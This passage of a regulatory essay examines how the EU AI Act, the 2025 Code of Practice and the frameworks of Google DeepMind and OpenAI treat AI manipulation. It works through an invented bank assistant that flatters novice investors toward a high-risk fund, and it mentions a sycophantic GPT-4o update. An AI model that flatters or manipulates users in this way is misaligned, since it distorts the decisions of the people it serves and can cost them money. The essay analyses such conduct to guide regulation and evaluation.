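The European Commission takes a similarly broad view in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. It accepts that a system can fall under the ban even if its provider intended no manipulation, for example because the system learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback that rewarded them. The guidelines aren't binding, and the courts will make the final decision. Under Recital 29 of the Act, a company needn't have intended the harm, but an intention to distort behaviour shouldn't be presumed if the distortion comes from outside factors that the company couldn't control or reasonably foresee.

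Transcripts could show that the invented bank's assistant flatters people. Proving the third condition requires a randomised trial, which can show that some customers would have chosen differently, but not which ones. A single customer suing the bank would therefore find it much harder to prove her case than a regulator would. On a literal reading, proof of purpose can replace evidence of effect only in the second condition, so an email revealing a plan to push the fund wouldn't be enough if no customer had changed a decision.

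The bank also has to measure whether people can make an informed decision. Franklin and colleagues break an informed decision into comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence. The bank could test comprehension by asking both groups to explain the fund's risks, and test understanding of the AI's influence by asking the assistant's users what they think affected their choice. If the users understood the risks as well as the page readers did, the bank could argue that the assistant had persuaded them without impairing their decision.

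The harm condition may be the hardest to meet. If a customer with £10,000 puts an extra 7% of it (£700) in the high-risk fund and the fund falls by 30%, she loses £210 on that money, which few people would call significant. Across 10,000 such customers, the loss is £2.1 million. The Act mentions harm to groups, but it is unclear whether many small losses add up to one significant harm. Experiments can't easily settle this, because their stakes have to be small. Akbulut and colleagues treat low-level harm to individuals as a possible sign of large-scale harm to a society.

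Slow changes are another difficulty. Franklin and colleagues wanted the Act to cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change what someone wants now and affect what she does much later. The adopted article still refers to behaviour and decisions. If the assistant gives Owen a taste for risk in January, and he acts on it in October by buying shares through another company, the regulator would struggle to connect the purchase to the assistant. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries similarly about chatbots that people use for therapy. He accepts that the Act covers cumulative harms, but doubts that it will prevent those that come from months of seemingly insignificant conversations. He also doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI will help, since they may become closely attached to it anyway.

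### The Code of Practice and company thresholds

Article 5 covers systems in use or on the market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under the Act, and can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. The code requires its signatories to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, particularly through long conversations or where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

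The invented bank's problem is different, because one bank's novices are hardly a large population and nobody is targeting them strategically. The developer of the underlying model might still have to consider the effect if hundreds of banks used the same model and it pushed all their customers in the same direction. The developer's purpose is largely irrelevant, because the code is about what a model makes possible. Akbulut and colleagues read both the code and the Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

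Google DeepMind set its own threshold in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which commits the company to extra precautions when a model becomes dangerous enough. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Counting manipulative replies can't establish this, especially since such counts didn't consistently predict effects in the company's own experiments. Establishing it requires studies of people, such as the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which expand on results that Google had published under the framework. Even those studies can't show severe harm directly, so somebody has to judge whether a shift in hypothetical investments implies a dangerous shift in real ones.

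OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original 2023 version had tracked it as a category of risk. The company reserved its tracked categories for severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left persuasion to its rules on model behaviour and on how customers may use its products. The change is defensible because the harm from persuasion is usually gradual and spread across many people, and a framework built for catastrophes may handle it badly. But it means that no measured effect on users' beliefs would by itself trigger the framework's precautions.

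The sycophantic update to GPT-4o came out later the same month. Tracking persuasion would not necessarily have prevented it, because a test of how well a model argues for an assigned position could easily miss a model that agrees with whatever its users already think. A threshold for persuasion would need to cover both kinds of influence.

| Rule | Outputs | Effects on users | Proof of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
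| Article 5(1)(a) | Can show the technique | Needed to show changed decisions; harm may be likely rather than actual | Can show the objective, but isn't essential on the Commission's reading |
| Code of Practice | Useful evidence of what a model can do | Stronger evidence of the same thing | Not needed |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold | Not enough alone | Needed, together with a judgement about severe harm | Not needed |
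| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No threshold for persuasion | No threshold for persuasion | No threshold for persuasion |
| OpenAI's rules on model behaviour | Enough to show a breach | Not needed | Not needed |

Companies write their own frameworks and can change them, as OpenAI did in 2025. An evaluator who reports that a model is below a company's threshold should therefore give the version and date of both the model and the framework.

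### Dividing responsibility for a combined effect

None of these rules fully settles who should answer for an effect that several parties cause together. In the last invented trial, changing both the bank's instructions and the provider's training removed 5 of the assistant's 7 points.

Each company can use the results to blame the other. The bank can argue that its instructions hardly matter, because changing them alone removes only 1 point. The provider can reply that dropping its ratings alone removes only 2. Both statements are true, but making both changes would remove 5 points. If each company had to answer only for the difference its own change would make, nobody would answer for the remaining 2.

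A better question is what each party could have known and changed. The provider controls the training and can see how its model behaves for many customers, so it should test whether its training rewards encourage flattery and tell the bank what it finds. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems even when those systems behave unpredictably, which is reasonable for a risk as well known as this one. But the provider may not know that the assistant will advise first-time investors, or that one of the funds earns the bank higher fees.

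The bank knows both and also controls the instructions, the memory and the choice of customers, so it should test the finished assistant on its own novice customers. If the provider refuses to retrain the model, the bank can still change its instructions, find another provider or stop offering the assistant to novices. The Act's ban reflects part of this division, since it covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The Chinese court that convicted the developers of AlienChat similarly blamed the people who built the app rather than those who built the underlying model.

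Customers have some responsibility for their own decisions. A customer who tells the assistant she is an experienced trader and asks it to talk her into the riskiest option has contributed a good deal to the result. But an ordinary novice can't see the assistant's instructions or training, and may not recognise the flattery. Her inexperience doesn't reduce the companies' responsibility, because they could easily foresee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists lack of sophistication and financial desperation among things that may make people vulnerable to manipulation, and a bank will find both among its customers.

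The bank may be best placed to remove an effect even when part of it depends on what customers bring. In the same trial, a neutral opening question removed most of the effect that remained among novices after both changes. The novices had done nothing wrong by asking about growth, and they could not have known that a different first question would have led to different advice. The bank knew this after the trial and could put the neutral question on the assistant's opening screen.
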